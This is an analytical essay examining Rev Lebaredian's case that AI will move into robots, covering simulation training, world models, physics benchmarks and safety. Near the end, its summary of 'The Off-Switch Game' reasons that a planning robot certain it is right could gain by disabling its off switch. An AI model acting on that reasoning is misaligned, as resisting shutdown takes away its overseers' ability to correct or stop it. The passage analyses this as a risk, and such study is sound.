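# Rev Lebaredian's claim that AI's next wave is physical

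## 2023 and 2024: how Lebaredian came to predict a move from text to machines

Physical AI is the chip company Nvidia's name for artificial intelligence that senses the physical world, decides what to do and acts through a machine, such as a robot arm or a car. Rev Lebaredian, who runs simulation technology at Nvidia, has argued since 2023 that AI will move into such machines after a first wave of systems that mostly handle text and images. He gives an economic reason, that most of the world's business concerns physical things, and a technical one, that the methods behind chatbots will carry over to movement. Nvidia sells processors and software for physical AI, which is a reason to check his argument step by step but not to dismiss it.

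Lebaredian came to robots from film. His early credits include visual effects for *Mighty Joe Young* and *Stuart Little*, according to *How AI robots learn just like babies* (2024), the TED AI Show podcast interview in which he made his fullest case. Nvidia's profile says he worked at Warner Brothers Digital and Disney's Dream Quest Images and had his own company, Steamboat Software, before joining Nvidia in 2002. He was vice president of Omniverse and simulation technology for most of the period covered here. The profile now calls him vice president of physical AI simulation, though The Robot Report, a trade publication, still used the older title in March 2026. In *5 questions for Rev Lebaredian*, he told Robertson (2024) that he had spent most of his life building fantasy worlds and the last ten years doing the inverse, putting the real world inside a computer.

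### Graphics processors, trained models and digital twins

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Video games need this because the computer has to work out the colour of every pixel on the screen many times a second. In the early 2000s Nvidia made its GPUs programmable so that game makers could control how light falls on plastic or wood. Scientists soon began to rewrite problems in fluid flow and molecular motion as graphics problems so they could use the chips' speed. In response, Nvidia released CUDA in 2006, a more natural way to program the chips for general work. As Lebaredian tells it, the company then waited six or seven years for someone to find a major use for it. At the end of 2012 two students and their professor at the University of Toronto found one with AlexNet, a neural network that beat every rival at sorting photographs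 into categories.

AlexNet is also Lebaredian's standard example of a trained model. The researchers gave a computer a huge stock of labelled photographs, and the computer adjusted the numbers inside the network until its answers matched the labels. The finished model is a program that can recognise a cat without anyone having written rules for doing so. Training a model this way takes computing power and examples, and language models are trained the same way on text from the internet. Much of Lebaredian's later argument is about the examples, because nobody has a collection showing how to pick things up that is as large as the internet's supply of text.

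A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real object or place that is accurate enough to plan and test with. At a March 2023 panel, which GamesBeat's *The industrial metaverse* (2023) transcribed, BMW described a twin of its future factory in Debrecen, Hungary, built about two years before production was due to begin there. Planners on several continents could walk through it together, move equipment and check the firefighting rules. Lebaredian leads Omniverse, Nvidia's software platform for building such worlds. In January 2025, he described it to TIME as a kind of video game that has to obey real-world physics. It uses OpenUSD, a format for 3D scenes that the film studio Pixar had released for anyone to use.

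### March 2023: the "industrial metaverse"

The panel, held at Nvidia's developer conference, GTC, was about the "industrial metaverse". Lebaredian defined the metaverse as the internet with a 3D interface, which people would use to design factories, cities and bridges as well as to play games. He made his argument about robots only when the moderator asked how generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) would affect the metaverse.

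His answer already contained most of what he has said since. He said large language models were amazing, but "they've never actually seen the world that the text describes". A robot has to perceive the world and act on it, so it has to learn how physics behaves. Nvidia had concluded that nobody could record enough data for this quickly or cheaply, so the company would have to generate it, using a more accurate form of game technology. Building virtual worlds is slow work for a small number of experts, but he said generative AI could do much of it. AI could then build virtual worlds that train better AI, which could build better worlds in turn.

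The remark about text was fair for models trained on text alone. By December 2024, when models were also learning from images and video, Lebaredian had softened it. He told The TED AI Show that written descriptions of a falling object or a book on a shelf carry some information about the physical world, but too little. The loop has a more serious weakness, because if a generated world gets friction slightly wrong, an AI trained in it learns the wrong friction, and nothing inside the loop corrects the mistake. Tony Hemmelgarn, who headed Siemens's industrial software business, described the missing correction on the same panel. He said that the value of a digital twin depends on how closely it matches reality, and that engineers must keep bringing measurements back from the real thing. The next section covers how well skills learned in simulation survive on real machines.

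Lebaredian told the panel in March 2023 that the wish to train robots and other AI came before the name Omniverse. In July 2024 he repeated the account to AOUSD, the industry alliance that maintains OpenUSD, saying that the first aim was a toolkit for training and testing AI that perceives. Both are his own retrospective accounts, but he gave the first a year before Nvidia's "physical AI" campaign, which suggests that he didn't attach robots to Omniverse only after the metaverse had gone out of fashion. He admits that he misjudged the customers. He had expected film and media companies to adopt Omniverse first and manufacturers last, but the order was almost reversed.

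### From "embodied AI" to "physical AI"

Two months after the panel, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, told a semiconductor conference in Antwerp that the next wave of AI would be "embodied AI". Nvidia (2023), in its report of the speech, defined the term as intelligent systems that can understand, reason about and interact with the physical world. Huang's examples were robots and self-driving vehicles, but also chatbots that are smarter because they understand physical things. He also showed VIMA, a model that follows instructions mixing words and pictures, such as to rearrange objects to match a given scene.

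Nvidia adopted the term "physical AI" gradually. Huang used it in his GTC keynote in March 2024, but Nvidia's written account, *GTC Wrap-Up* (2024), still used "embodied AI" when it introduced GR00T, a general model for humanoid robots. In June, Huang said in Taiwan before the Computex trade show, "The next wave of AI is physical AI," as Quartz reported. About two weeks later, Lebaredian used the term in an Nvidia press release (2024), describing machines "powered by generative physical AI". This is an early dated use by him, though perhaps not his first.

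Neither term began at Nvidia. Robotics researchers were writing about "embodied artificial intelligence" by the early 2000s, and in 2020 Aslan Miriyev and Mirko Kovač used "physical artificial intelligence" in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Nvidia hardly separates the two. In an explainer first posted in October 2024, Nvidia (2024) defines physical AI as "the embodiment of artificial intelligence" in robots, warehouses, factories and other autonomous systems. Others were backing the same idea under another label. NBC Philadelphia's *For Nvidia, spatial AI and the ‘omniverse' entering physical world*, a CNBC story from autumn 2024, covered Lebaredian's work alongside World Labs, Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, which was building "large world models" of three-dimensional space.

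The change in who the virtual worlds were for matters more than the labels. In March 2023, the metaverse was for people wearing headsets, and robots came up in answer to a question. By late 2024, the virtual worlds were mainly for robots.

### The 100 trillion dollar argument

On The TED AI Show in December 2024, Lebaredian explained why Nvidia had picked robotics. He said that once AlexNet had shown what trained models could do, the company asked which models would be most valuable. He valued the computing industry at between 2 and 5 trillion dollars a year, and the industries that deal with "the world of atoms", including transport, manufacturing and drug discovery, at 100 trillion. AI had gone to text and images first, he said, because that material was already digital, while factories had been largely untouched by computing and looked much as they had 50 years earlier. He argued that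 extending AI to the physical world would "unlock that hundred trillion dollar market".

Lebaredian's remark about factories is too strong. On the 2023 panel, Michele Melchiorre of BMW recalled working on simulations of car assembly as a young engineer at Mercedes-Benz almost 35 years earlier. Later in the same podcast, Lebaredian mentioned the big robot arms long used in car plants. Those plants mostly lacked machinery that could cope with situations its programmers had not foreseen, and that narrower claim would have supported his argument just as well.

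Lebaredian's figure of 100 trillion dollars for physical industry needs more care. Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which draws on International Monetary Fund projections, puts world output at 123.6 trillion dollars for 2026. His figure is about four fifths of that, and a larger share of the smaller economy of 2024, when he was speaking. He seems to have taken roughly everything people produce and subtracted computing, but much of what remains is not physical in any useful sense. IndexMundi's *Services, value added (current US$)*, which reproduces World Bank data, puts services at 56.7 trillion dollars in 2019, including banking, government, education and real estate. Subtracting that from the 2026 total leaves about 67 trillion for farms, mines, building sites, factories and utilities, and the true remainder must be lower because services have grown since 2019.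 Some services do count as physical in Lebaredian's sense, because transport, shops, hotels and hospitals all involve people moving things. A defensible total for physical industry therefore lies somewhere between that remainder and his 100 trillion, and it depends on how much of the work in services such as hospitals is counted as physical.

Lebaredian's number could be right if he meant total sales rather than GDP. GDP counts only value added, which is what a business produces minus what it buys from others. Total sales count steel once when the mill sells it and again in the price of the car, so physical industry could well pass 100 trillion by that measure. He did not say which measure he meant.

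Even if the figure is right, it does not measure a market for robots. The 2 to 5 trillion is the size of the industry that sells computing, while the 100 trillion is everything the possible customers of robotics produce, including the wages, the rent and the ore. Dividing one by the other makes the physical opportunity look 20 to 50 times the digital one, but the ratio means little. Banks run on computers, and no one counts the whole of banking as a market for computers. In a rough like-for-like comparison, Lebaredian's numbers imply that computing earns 2 to 5 per cent of everything the world produces. If robotics one day took the same share of his 100 trillion, it would earn about 2 to 5 trillion a year. That is far less than 100 trillion, but it would equal the computing industry and is a plausible motive for Nvidia's investment.

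Nvidia's own figures have been inconsistent. In January 2025 Huang spoke of "the $50 trillion manufacturing and logistics industries", in a statement carried by the hardware site TechPowerUp. That figure could fit within Lebaredian's larger total, since it covers fewer sectors. Two months later, Nvidia's *GTC 2025* (2025) called physical AI a $50 trillion opportunity but listed healthcare "and other industries" alongside manufacturing and logistics, so the same total now covered more industries. Lebaredian's most careful version came in January 2025, when he told TIME of "$100 trillion of stuff that could be helped by robots". This is a much weaker claim than saying robots have a $100 trillion market, and it is the version the evidence supports.

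### What counts as a robot

Lebaredian argued that computing had never had a proper bridge to the physical world, and that robots are that bridge. He defines a robot as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors, decides how to act, acts, and then perceives the result and repeats the cycle. A self-driving car qualifies, since it watches the traffic, plans a route and steers. So does the turnstile in the lobby of Nvidia's headquarters. Its cameras detect him walking up, an image classifier not very different from AlexNet identifies him, a database confirms that he may enter, and the gate opens and adds one to a count of people inside. "So this building is essentially a robot," he concluded. Fudzilla's *Nvidia’s VP Discusses AI Beyond generative* (2024) reported that he gave the same broad definition in a keynote in Yerevan in October 2024. He also called virtual reality headsets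 half a robot, because they perceive but leave the decision to the wearer.

This definition makes sense as engineering, because a car, a warehouse and a robot arm do share a loop, and someone who builds tools for that loop can hope to sell them for all three. But it makes a forecast hard to test. At the March 2024 conference, Huang said, "Everything that moves in the future will be robotic" (King, 2024, *Jensen Huang unveils new Nvidia super-chip before robots come onstage*). By Lebaredian's definition, a supermarket door that opens when a shopper approaches is already robotic, and so is a car that brakes by itself when the one in front stops. A world in which everything that moves is robotic might then look like the present one with more sensors, and it is hard to think of an observation in 2035 that would show the forecast to have been wrong.

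The economic argument has the same problem. It covers every physical industry because it defines robots broadly enough to include turnstiles, but turnstiles will not transform those industries. The economic gains depend on machines that can do work that now requires a person or a machine built and programmed for one job.

Nvidia's own definition of physical AI is more useful here. According to Quartz, the company described it in June 2024 as models that can "understand instructions and autonomously perform complex tasks in the real world". The turnstile and the supermarket door do neither. A forecast that machines meeting this description will become common in factories, on roads and in homes could turn out false, and Lebaredian should be held to that forecast.

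### One general model, and a human shape

He expects such machines to be developed the way language applications were. He says early systems combined several narrow models, such as one to spot pedestrians and another to read signs. Robotics is now moving towards single models built on the transformer, the network design behind language models, which learns patterns from almost any kind of data. A developer would train one large model on how the physical world generally behaves and then adapt it to a particular job, as companies adapt GPT or Llama. The same base model could control a warehouse arm, a delivery cart or a drone.

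Lebaredian pointed to Waymo's driverless taxis as evidence that AI was already at work in the physical world. He had watched five of them collect passengers at Phoenix airport while the passengers stared at their phones. The taxis are good evidence that a machine can handle a hard physical task in public, but they are little evidence about general models, because a fleet built from narrow models and years of work on a few cities would have looked the same from the kerb. Lebaredian acknowledged that he did not know exactly what was inside a Waymo. When asked how mature the general approach was, he declined to place it on the scale from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and said "we're at the very beginning". The analogy with language models is also limited because robotics has no equivalent of the internet to learn from. Lebaredian's answer is that most of the data will come from simulation.

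Lebaredian's belief in a general model leads him to favor humanoid robots. "We believe the most important robots coming are humanoids," he said at Nvidia's AI Summit in October 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. People built their factories, hospitals, kitchens and stairs for the human body, so a robot of roughly that shape can work in them without a refit. It is also easier to teach, because a person can demonstrate a task directly and there may be billions of hours of video of people doing things. He said engineers could have built the bodies long ago, but had no reason to while nobody could make them clever enough. He said a general-purpose robot brain was now "in spitting distance".

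On the podcast, he himself raised the standard objection that a specialised machine usually beats a general one at its own job, which is why car factories use arms bolted to the floor. He replied that a general brain calls for a general body, and that even humanoids will come in specialised kinds. This holds for a kitchen, where the tasks are many and brief. It is weaker for factories and warehouses, which he expects humanoids to reach first, because their floors are flat, one task may fill a whole shift, and the owner can rearrange the building. Agustin Huerta of Globant, an Nvidia partner, accepted the case for human-like robots in the story that NBC Philadelphia carried, but predicted that buildings would get wider doors, and ramps and lifts in place of stairs, to suit robots. Rules on access for disabled people already require some of these changes, and ramps and lifts make legs less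 necessary. The argument from human spaces therefore supports arms, hands and a human reach better than it supports walking. So does the argument from video, since much of the video is useful for what it shows of hands.

The robots' bodies were not quite ready either. In Yerevan the same month, according to Fudzilla, the hard problems included dexterity, balance, perception and safety. Better software helps with balance, but making a hand that can feel what it holds is partly a hardware problem.

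He was less definite about timing. He told the CNBC reporter that change on the factory floor would take years, not decades. At about the same time, he told Robertson that nobody can know when a technology will arrive while people are still getting excited about it, and that "no technology is ultimately overhyped", only overhyped for the moment. He again cited the robotaxi as proof, since it drew a lot of hype ten years earlier, looked overhyped for a while and was now a routine ride. But he could notice robotaxis at the airport only because they had arrived, so they are not evidence about hyped technologies that never did.

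Elsewhere in that conversation he was less fatalistic. One of the books that shaped his thinking was *The Difference Engine*, a novel by William Gibson and Bruce Sterling in which computers arrive a century early, in the age of steam. He concluded from it that the pace of technology depends on what people decide to build. He then suggested that the US government hold a public robotics contest, perhaps to build the factory of the future. A similar contest run by DARPA, the military research agency, had set off the race to build driverless cars.

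## 2024 to 2026: training robots in simulation and what they can now do

A general model for robots needs examples of how the physical world behaves, and Lebaredian has said since the 2023 panel that simulators will have to supply them. On The TED AI Show he gave the example of a child running into the road. A self-driving car has to recognise the child in any city, season and light, and perhaps in falling volcanic ash if it drives in Hawaii. Engineers can't put real children in front of moving cars to film this, but they can simulate the scene thousands of times, changing the weather and time of day each time.

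The simulator also labels the pictures. People had to mark which of AlexNet's training photographs showed cats, and people are slow and make mistakes. A simulator already stores the position of every object in the scene. Its synthetic data, meaning training examples that a computer produces, can therefore include correct labels for exactly which pixels show the child and how far away the child is.

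### Practice by trial and error

Labelled pictures teach a machine to recognise things, but it also has to learn to move. To teach movement, Lebaredian relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward when they bring it closer to a goal. He compares this to a baby learning how things fall by throwing food around. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used the method to teach a four-legged robot called ANYmal to walk over rough ground and stairs. The training took place in Isaac Gym, an early Nvidia robot simulator.

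They built a large virtual terrain of slopes, stairs and blocks and placed 4,096 copies of the robot on it. One neural network, called the policy, controlled every copy. It took in the robot's speed, its joint angles and 108 measurements of the nearby ground, and output a target position for each joint. The reward went up when a robot moved at the commanded speed and down when it strained its motors or hit its knees. After every 24 time steps, the training program adjusted the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. A robot that crossed its patch of terrain started the next attempt on a harder one, and a robot that fell well short went back to an easier one. On the stairs, the height of each step increased with difficulty from 5 to 20 centimetres.

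No simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy can learn to depend on the simulator's errors. It then performs worse on a real machine, a loss known as the simulation-to-reality gap. The usual remedy is to vary the simulation. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a different ground friction, between 0.5 and 1.25, pushed it every ten seconds and added noise to its sensor readings. A policy that copes with that range of friction will probably cope with a real floor that falls within it. This helps only with errors in the properties that engineers thought to vary. The real ANYmal climbed stairs, but its laser-scanned map of the ground was much worse than the perfect one it had trained with, and the researchers had to limit its speed to 0.6 metres per second.

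Robots that see through cameras often need another stage of training. *Isaac Lab* (2025), Nvidia's paper on the successor to Isaac Gym, describes a "teacher" policy that trains with information available only in simulation, such as the exact position of a cup. A "student" policy then learns to copy the teacher from camera images alone. Only the student runs on the real robot, because the cup's exact position isn't available there.

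### Simulated hours per real hour

Lebaredian said on the podcast that for every real second "we can do millions of seconds in the simulated world". The ANYmal experiment gives a way to check this. Each robot took 24 steps per update for 1,500 updates, and a step covered a fiftieth of a second:

4,096 robots × 24 steps × 1,500 updates ÷ 50 steps per second = 2,949,120 seconds, or about 819 hours

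The run took just under 20 minutes on one GPU, or roughly 2,460 simulated hours per real hour. Reaching one million simulated hours per real hour would take about 400 such GPUs. *Isaac Lab* reports between 900,000 and 1.6 million steps per second for two robot-arm tasks on eight newer GPUs. If those steps also lasted a fiftieth of a second, reaching a million hours per hour would take roughly 250 to 450 of the newer GPUs. Large data centres have far more than that, so Lebaredian's figure is attainable there, but not on a researcher's workstation.

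These hours are less useful than they sound, however, because they were spread across thousands of robots, and each ANYmal had practised for only 12 minutes by the end of training. The simulator gained its advantage entirely by running the robots side by side, not by speeding up any one robot's experience. Lebaredian also argued that doubling the computer doubles the simulation, so that "the scaling laws apply here in a profound way". He is right about the amount of simulation, which *Isaac Lab* found to grow almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, but more simulation does not always improve learning. When Rudin and colleagues added robots but kept the amount of data per update the same, performance eventually dropped sharply, because each robot's stretch of experience had become too short to learn from.

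### Cosmos and action tokens

Someone also has to build all these scenes. Lebaredian told Rubloff, in *Interview with Rev Lebaredian*, that the one simulation problem he would solve instantly if he could is turning raw sensor data into a full 3D world, including what things are made of and how they behave. Cosmos, which Nvidia released in January 2025, partly avoids the problem. It is a family of world models, which predict how a scene will change, usually as video. They learn from recordings how scenes tend to change, instead of calculating it from the equations of physics as a conventional simulator does. As an example, Lebaredian described giving the model a picture of a sunny road and asking to see it under snow, according to Calcalist's *Inside Nvidia's quest to build AI that understands physics*.

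*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes two parts a robot developer needs: a policy that chooses actions, and a world model in which the policy can practise without breaking anything. Nvidia trains a general world model, which developers then adapt to their own robot or car. *Cosmos 3* (2026) combined language, images, video, audio and action in one system, so developers no longer have to connect separate models for describing a scene, predicting how it will change and acting in it.

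SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia* (2025) reported that Lebaredian explained how a robot's model produces actions at a briefing for industry analysts in August 2025. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs more tokens. A robot's model takes in sensor readings as well as text, and outputs "action tokens", which set the motor forces in a robot arm or the steering, braking and acceleration in a car. This is the technical basis for his claim that the methods behind chatbots will carry over to movement, since a network that can learn which word comes next might also learn which movement comes next.

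### Do video models obey physics?

A robot picks up the errors of the world it trains in, so researchers have tested how well video models follow physics. One common test, Physics-IQ, gives a model the start of a real video and compares its continuation with what happened. Early models, including OpenAI's Sora, did badly, and *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) notes that how realistic a video looked was a poor guide to how well it followed physics.

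*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the physics in generated videos directly, using 40 small experiments with known answers. For instance, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed, so a program can track the ball and measure both lengths in pixels. Two pendulums of equal length should swing in time even if one carries a heavier weight. Gao and colleagues gave eight models, including a version of Cosmos 3, four attempts at each task, producing 1,280 videos. Physics counted for 85 per cent of the score and visual consistency for the rest. A video in which objects flickered or vanished got no marks for physics.

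The best model scored 57.76 out of 100. Nearly correct videos earn partial marks, so the score is not the percentage of videos that were correct. Still, a school class could do these experiments, and the test dates from October 2026.

Nvidia's models have not led on physics either. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (June 2026) had an AI model answer detailed questions about each generated video. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.69 on physics, Google's Veo 3 scored 0.68 and Nvidia's Cosmos 2.5 scored 0.46. All three nearly always showed the right objects. The scores are rough because the judging model was weak. Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 got only 64.6 per cent of that test's physics questions right.

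How much physical accuracy matters depends on the job. A snowy version of a real road can help train a car's vision even if the snowflakes fall at the wrong speed. Pushing in a plug requires more accuracy, because success depends on the exact forces of contact. For work like this, Nvidia still offers simulators based on equations. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an Nvidia blog post from November, describes a company that is using one of these simulators to train a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables.

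### Is simulation the "only way"?

Lebaredian told The TED AI Show that simulation was "the only way" to get all the data robots need, and he said much the same at the August 2025 briefing. He argued that recording the real world is too expensive and slow, and sometimes too dangerous. *Isaac Lab* adds that recordings mostly show ordinary conditions, which leaves robots unprepared for crashes and breakdowns. Later in the podcast, Lebaredian made the weaker claim that "a lot, if not most" of the data would come from simulation.

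Nvidia's leading robot model, GR00T 2, introduced in November 2026, is evidence against both versions. Its initial training used about 403,000 hours of video that people had filmed from their own point of view, according to 易's article for the Chinese site Huxiu, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026). Nvidia added 10,000 hours of people working with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of robots under remote control. All of this is recorded data. In one comparison, as Nvidia increased the amount of human video, the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50 to 70 per cent. GR00T 2 is built on Cosmos, but that doesn't support the claim, because Lebaredian told Calcalist that video is also the main data source for world models.

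An earlier Nvidia project, EgoScale, had produced similar evidence. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that the project's robots, which had five-fingered hands, completed 30 per cent of the work in their test tasks after training on 1,000 hours of human video, and 71 per cent after 20,000 hours. Nvidia called this the first scaling law for robot dexterity. Other robots may benefit less, because EgoScale's robot hand closely resembled a human one and the developers also needed about 50 hours of carefully matched human recordings and 4 hours of robot data.

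Human video doesn't include motor commands, which used to limit its value for robots. GR00T 2 gets around this by predicting the next images along with the next movements. A video of someone fitting a part into a slot shows what happens when the two meet, and the model can learn that without knowing what the person's muscles did. Lebaredian had cited the billions of hours of video of people as a reason to build humanoids, but he seems to have underrated how much that argument weakened his other one.

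In driving, companies such as Google send out cars full of sensors to record millions of miles. Lebaredian's objection, he told Rubloff, is that the owner of such a fleet never knows which rare events its cars haven't encountered. But a simulator has the same limitation, because an engineer must think of an event before building it. Lebaredian added that simulation becomes the best tool "once we know that kind of event exists". That is a sensible division of labour, in which recordings reveal that an event can happen and engineers use a simulator to turn that one case into thousands.

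There is good evidence that simulation helps as a supplement to real recordings. Nvidia reports that combining a small set of real demonstrations with a large amount of simulated data raised robots' success rate by 38 per cent on average. It also says it developed an earlier model, GR00T N1.5, in 36 hours using data from world models, and that collecting the data by hand would have taken months. Lebaredian's claim would have been well supported if he had called simulation the cheapest way to supplement scarce recordings.

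Two well-known roboticists doubted in 2025 that either kind of data would be enough. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Science Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text behind a large language model, and that no comparable amount of data exists for robots. He thought simulation worked for walking and acrobatics but not for skilled use of the hands, and wanted companies to put conventionally engineered robots to work and collect data from them. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that video would not teach robots to use their hands because it does not record touch.

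Nvidia's engineers have tried to answer both Brooks and Goldberg. Isaac Lab can simulate touch sensors, and its paper cites a many-fingered hand that learned entirely from simulated images and then worked in reality. The newest version can also simulate cables, cloth and a strawberry that gives way under a robot's grip. GR00T 2 is stronger evidence, because it can assemble toys even though its human video contains no touch data. That video runs to 403,000 hours, or about 46 years, a tiny fraction of Goldberg's 100,000. This makes Brooks's claim look too strong, but he still has a point about delicate work. 易 lists touch, control of contact forces and recovery from mistakes among the things that need much more engineering before such robots can run for long periods in factories.

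### What robots could do by late 2026

Nvidia tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that its robot had not done before. With no demonstrations, it succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts on average. One demonstration per task raised this to 71 per cent, and five raised it to 95 per cent. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time, and the retraining took about half an hour on one graphics card. Docca makes clear that the 95 per cent is an average over all 50 tasks, though some reports gave it as the result for a single task.

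Learning a new task in under an hour is a large advance on programming an industrial arm for one job. A 5 per cent failure rate is still a problem in a factory, where a robot that repeats a task 1,000 times a shift would fail about 50 times. Nvidia reduced such failures by having a general reasoning model direct GR00T 2, plan and check the work, and deal with dropped parts. This raised the robot's successes at assembling three kinds of toy from between 71 and 84 in 100 attempts to 97 or 98.

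Like Nvidia, Google DeepMind (2026) is cutting the data that a robot needs. It said in July that one of its models, designed to run on the robot itself, could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

The results most relevant to Lebaredian's theory came from models not built mainly for robots. 易 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model, completed 74.8 per cent of the tasks in a simulated benchmark called RoboLab-120, ahead of several specialised robot models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a set of simulated two-armed tasks, up from 27.6 per cent for the previous version.

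In 2023 Lebaredian said that language models had never seen the world their text describes, and concluded that robots need models specially trained in physics. These results weaken that conclusion. A model made largely for coding and reasoning can evidently learn enough about objects and space to control a robot successfully more often than not, at least in a simulator, before the simulation-to-reality gap lowers its success rate. The results do not refute his point about language models, because today's models learn from images as well as text, and a model trained only on text might do much worse.

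The specialised models' main remaining advantage is speed. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per action, which is too slow for a robot that is losing its balance. The small version of GR00T 2 takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction and runs on the robot itself. The toy-assembly test suggests that the two kinds of model will work together, with the slow one planning and the fast one controlling movement. Lebaredian described something close to this at the August 2025 briefing, when he spoke of combining the abstract knowledge in language models with an understanding of physics.

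### "Around the corner"

Nvidia's forecasts of timing have been less precise than its engineering. Jensen Huang said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was "around the corner", and a year later that it "is here". Lebaredian was just as optimistic when he told Rubloff that humanoids were already "doing actual jobs" in factories and warehouses and that it was "going to move fast from here". He was more careful at the August 2025 briefing, where he said Nvidia had "a line of sight" to a general-purpose robot brain but spoke of what would follow "once we crack this problem".

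By December 2026, the moment had not arrived in the sense most people would understand it, as a product that the public suddenly takes up. GR00T 2's first users are mostly trying it out. Nexuni is testing it on laundry, Siemens is evaluating it for industry, and Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing. Lebaredian told a conference in Washington on 1 December that robots were already moving containers in warehouses and helping to build cars (권, 2026, *엔비디아 부사장 "美 제조업 부흥, 인간·기계 협업에 달렸다"*), but he described the wider effect on physical industry as still to come.

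The comparison with ChatGPT was probably poor from the start. Anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT the day it came out, but someone has to build, deliver and maintain every robot, so even perfect robot software would spread slowly. What GR00T 2 does with five demonstrations is closer to GPT-3, the 2020 model that could pick up a new task from a few examples and came out about two and a half years before ChatGPT.

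## 2024 to 2026: his answers on safety, human control and jobs

At the end of the December 2024 episode of The TED AI Show, the host asked Lebaredian what could go wrong with AI in the physical world. He called it potentially the most powerful technology people have ever had and said they should deploy it carefully. He said the most important thing is to keep "some human in the loop somewhere in the process". People must be able to turn the system off, he said, and nothing should happen without their explicit knowledge and permission.

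That answer does not distinguish between several kinds of control. In the strictest, a person approves each action before the machine takes it. In a looser kind, often called a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. In the loosest, someone could stop the machine but may not be watching. Lebaredian's demand for permission suggests approval of each action, but "somewhere in the process" would also cover the loosest kind, even if the off switch were hard to reach.

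Nobody can approve a self-driving car's actions one at a time. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 14 metres a second while constantly adjusting its steering and brakes. Nvidia's GR00T 2 takes 124 milliseconds per prediction, so a person approving each one would have to give about 29,000 approvals an hour. A robotaxi passenger instead gives permission once, by naming a destination. The passengers Lebaredian saw at Phoenix airport were staring at their phones, not supervising the car.

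The remaining option is the off switch, but stopping a car safely is itself difficult. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, misclassified the crash as a side impact and then began pulling over, dragging her about six metres. This all happened within seconds, so a remote off switch would have helped only if someone had been watching that car at the time.

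Lebaredian gave a gentler example from Nvidia's headquarters, where sensors record where people have walked and a system uses the data to send robot floor cleaners only to those areas. An off switch works well here because a halted floor cleaner hurts no one. But nobody approves the routes, so if a sensor failed and the cleaners skipped a corridor for a month, people might not know to press the switch. It is also unclear whether he means permission from Nvidia, which chose to install the system, or from the people whose movements it tracks.

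Even permission for a particular action doesn't make the action safe. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes humanoids working in an imagined care home in 2036, and opens with the order to run a bath, "nice and toasty". A robot that made the water hot enough to scald a frail resident would still have met all of Lebaredian's conditions, since a person gave the order, knew what was happening and could have switched the robot off.

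An off switch also has to keep working when the machine can plan. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their robot can act at once, or it can propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 points to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it costs 10:

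- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

A robot therefore gains by leaving its off switch alone when it is unsure what people want. If it is certain it is right, it gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide, and it does better by disabling the switch if it expects that person to make mistakes. Today's robot policies mostly reproduce movements and don't reason about their switches. But Nvidia has already used a general reasoning model to direct GR00T 2 in assembling toys, and Lebaredian's safeguard depends on such planners always letting people stop them.

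### Millions of simulated hours

Lebaredian also wants developers to test a robot's brain in simulation before they release it. He told TIME that mistakes there harm no one. According to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Bets the Future on a Robot Workforce*, he made the same argument in October 2025 about surgical robots, which could operate for millions of hours in simulation instead of on patients.

Some arithmetic on road deaths shows why this is attractive. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were as safe as American drivers. The human rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If cars cause r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3:

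3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A simulator running a million hours per real hour would cover the same distance in 11 hours.

But the result would hold only inside the simulator. If engineers never thought to simulate a hazard that occurs once every 50 million miles of real driving, and the car's response killed one person each time, that hazard alone would cause two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. The car would still pass the simulated test however long it ran. Engineers could easily leave out, for example, a pedestrian thrown into the car's path by another vehicle. In January 2026, Jensen Huang conceded that the physical world is "diverse and unpredictable" (Fortune, 2026).

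Using the same simulator for training and testing makes this worse, because a policy that has learned to rely on the wrong friction will be tested with the same error. A simulated crash is still a good reason to delay a release, but simulated testing is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out, so even a million hours without a crash are a weak reason to approve it.

### Certified chips and European rules

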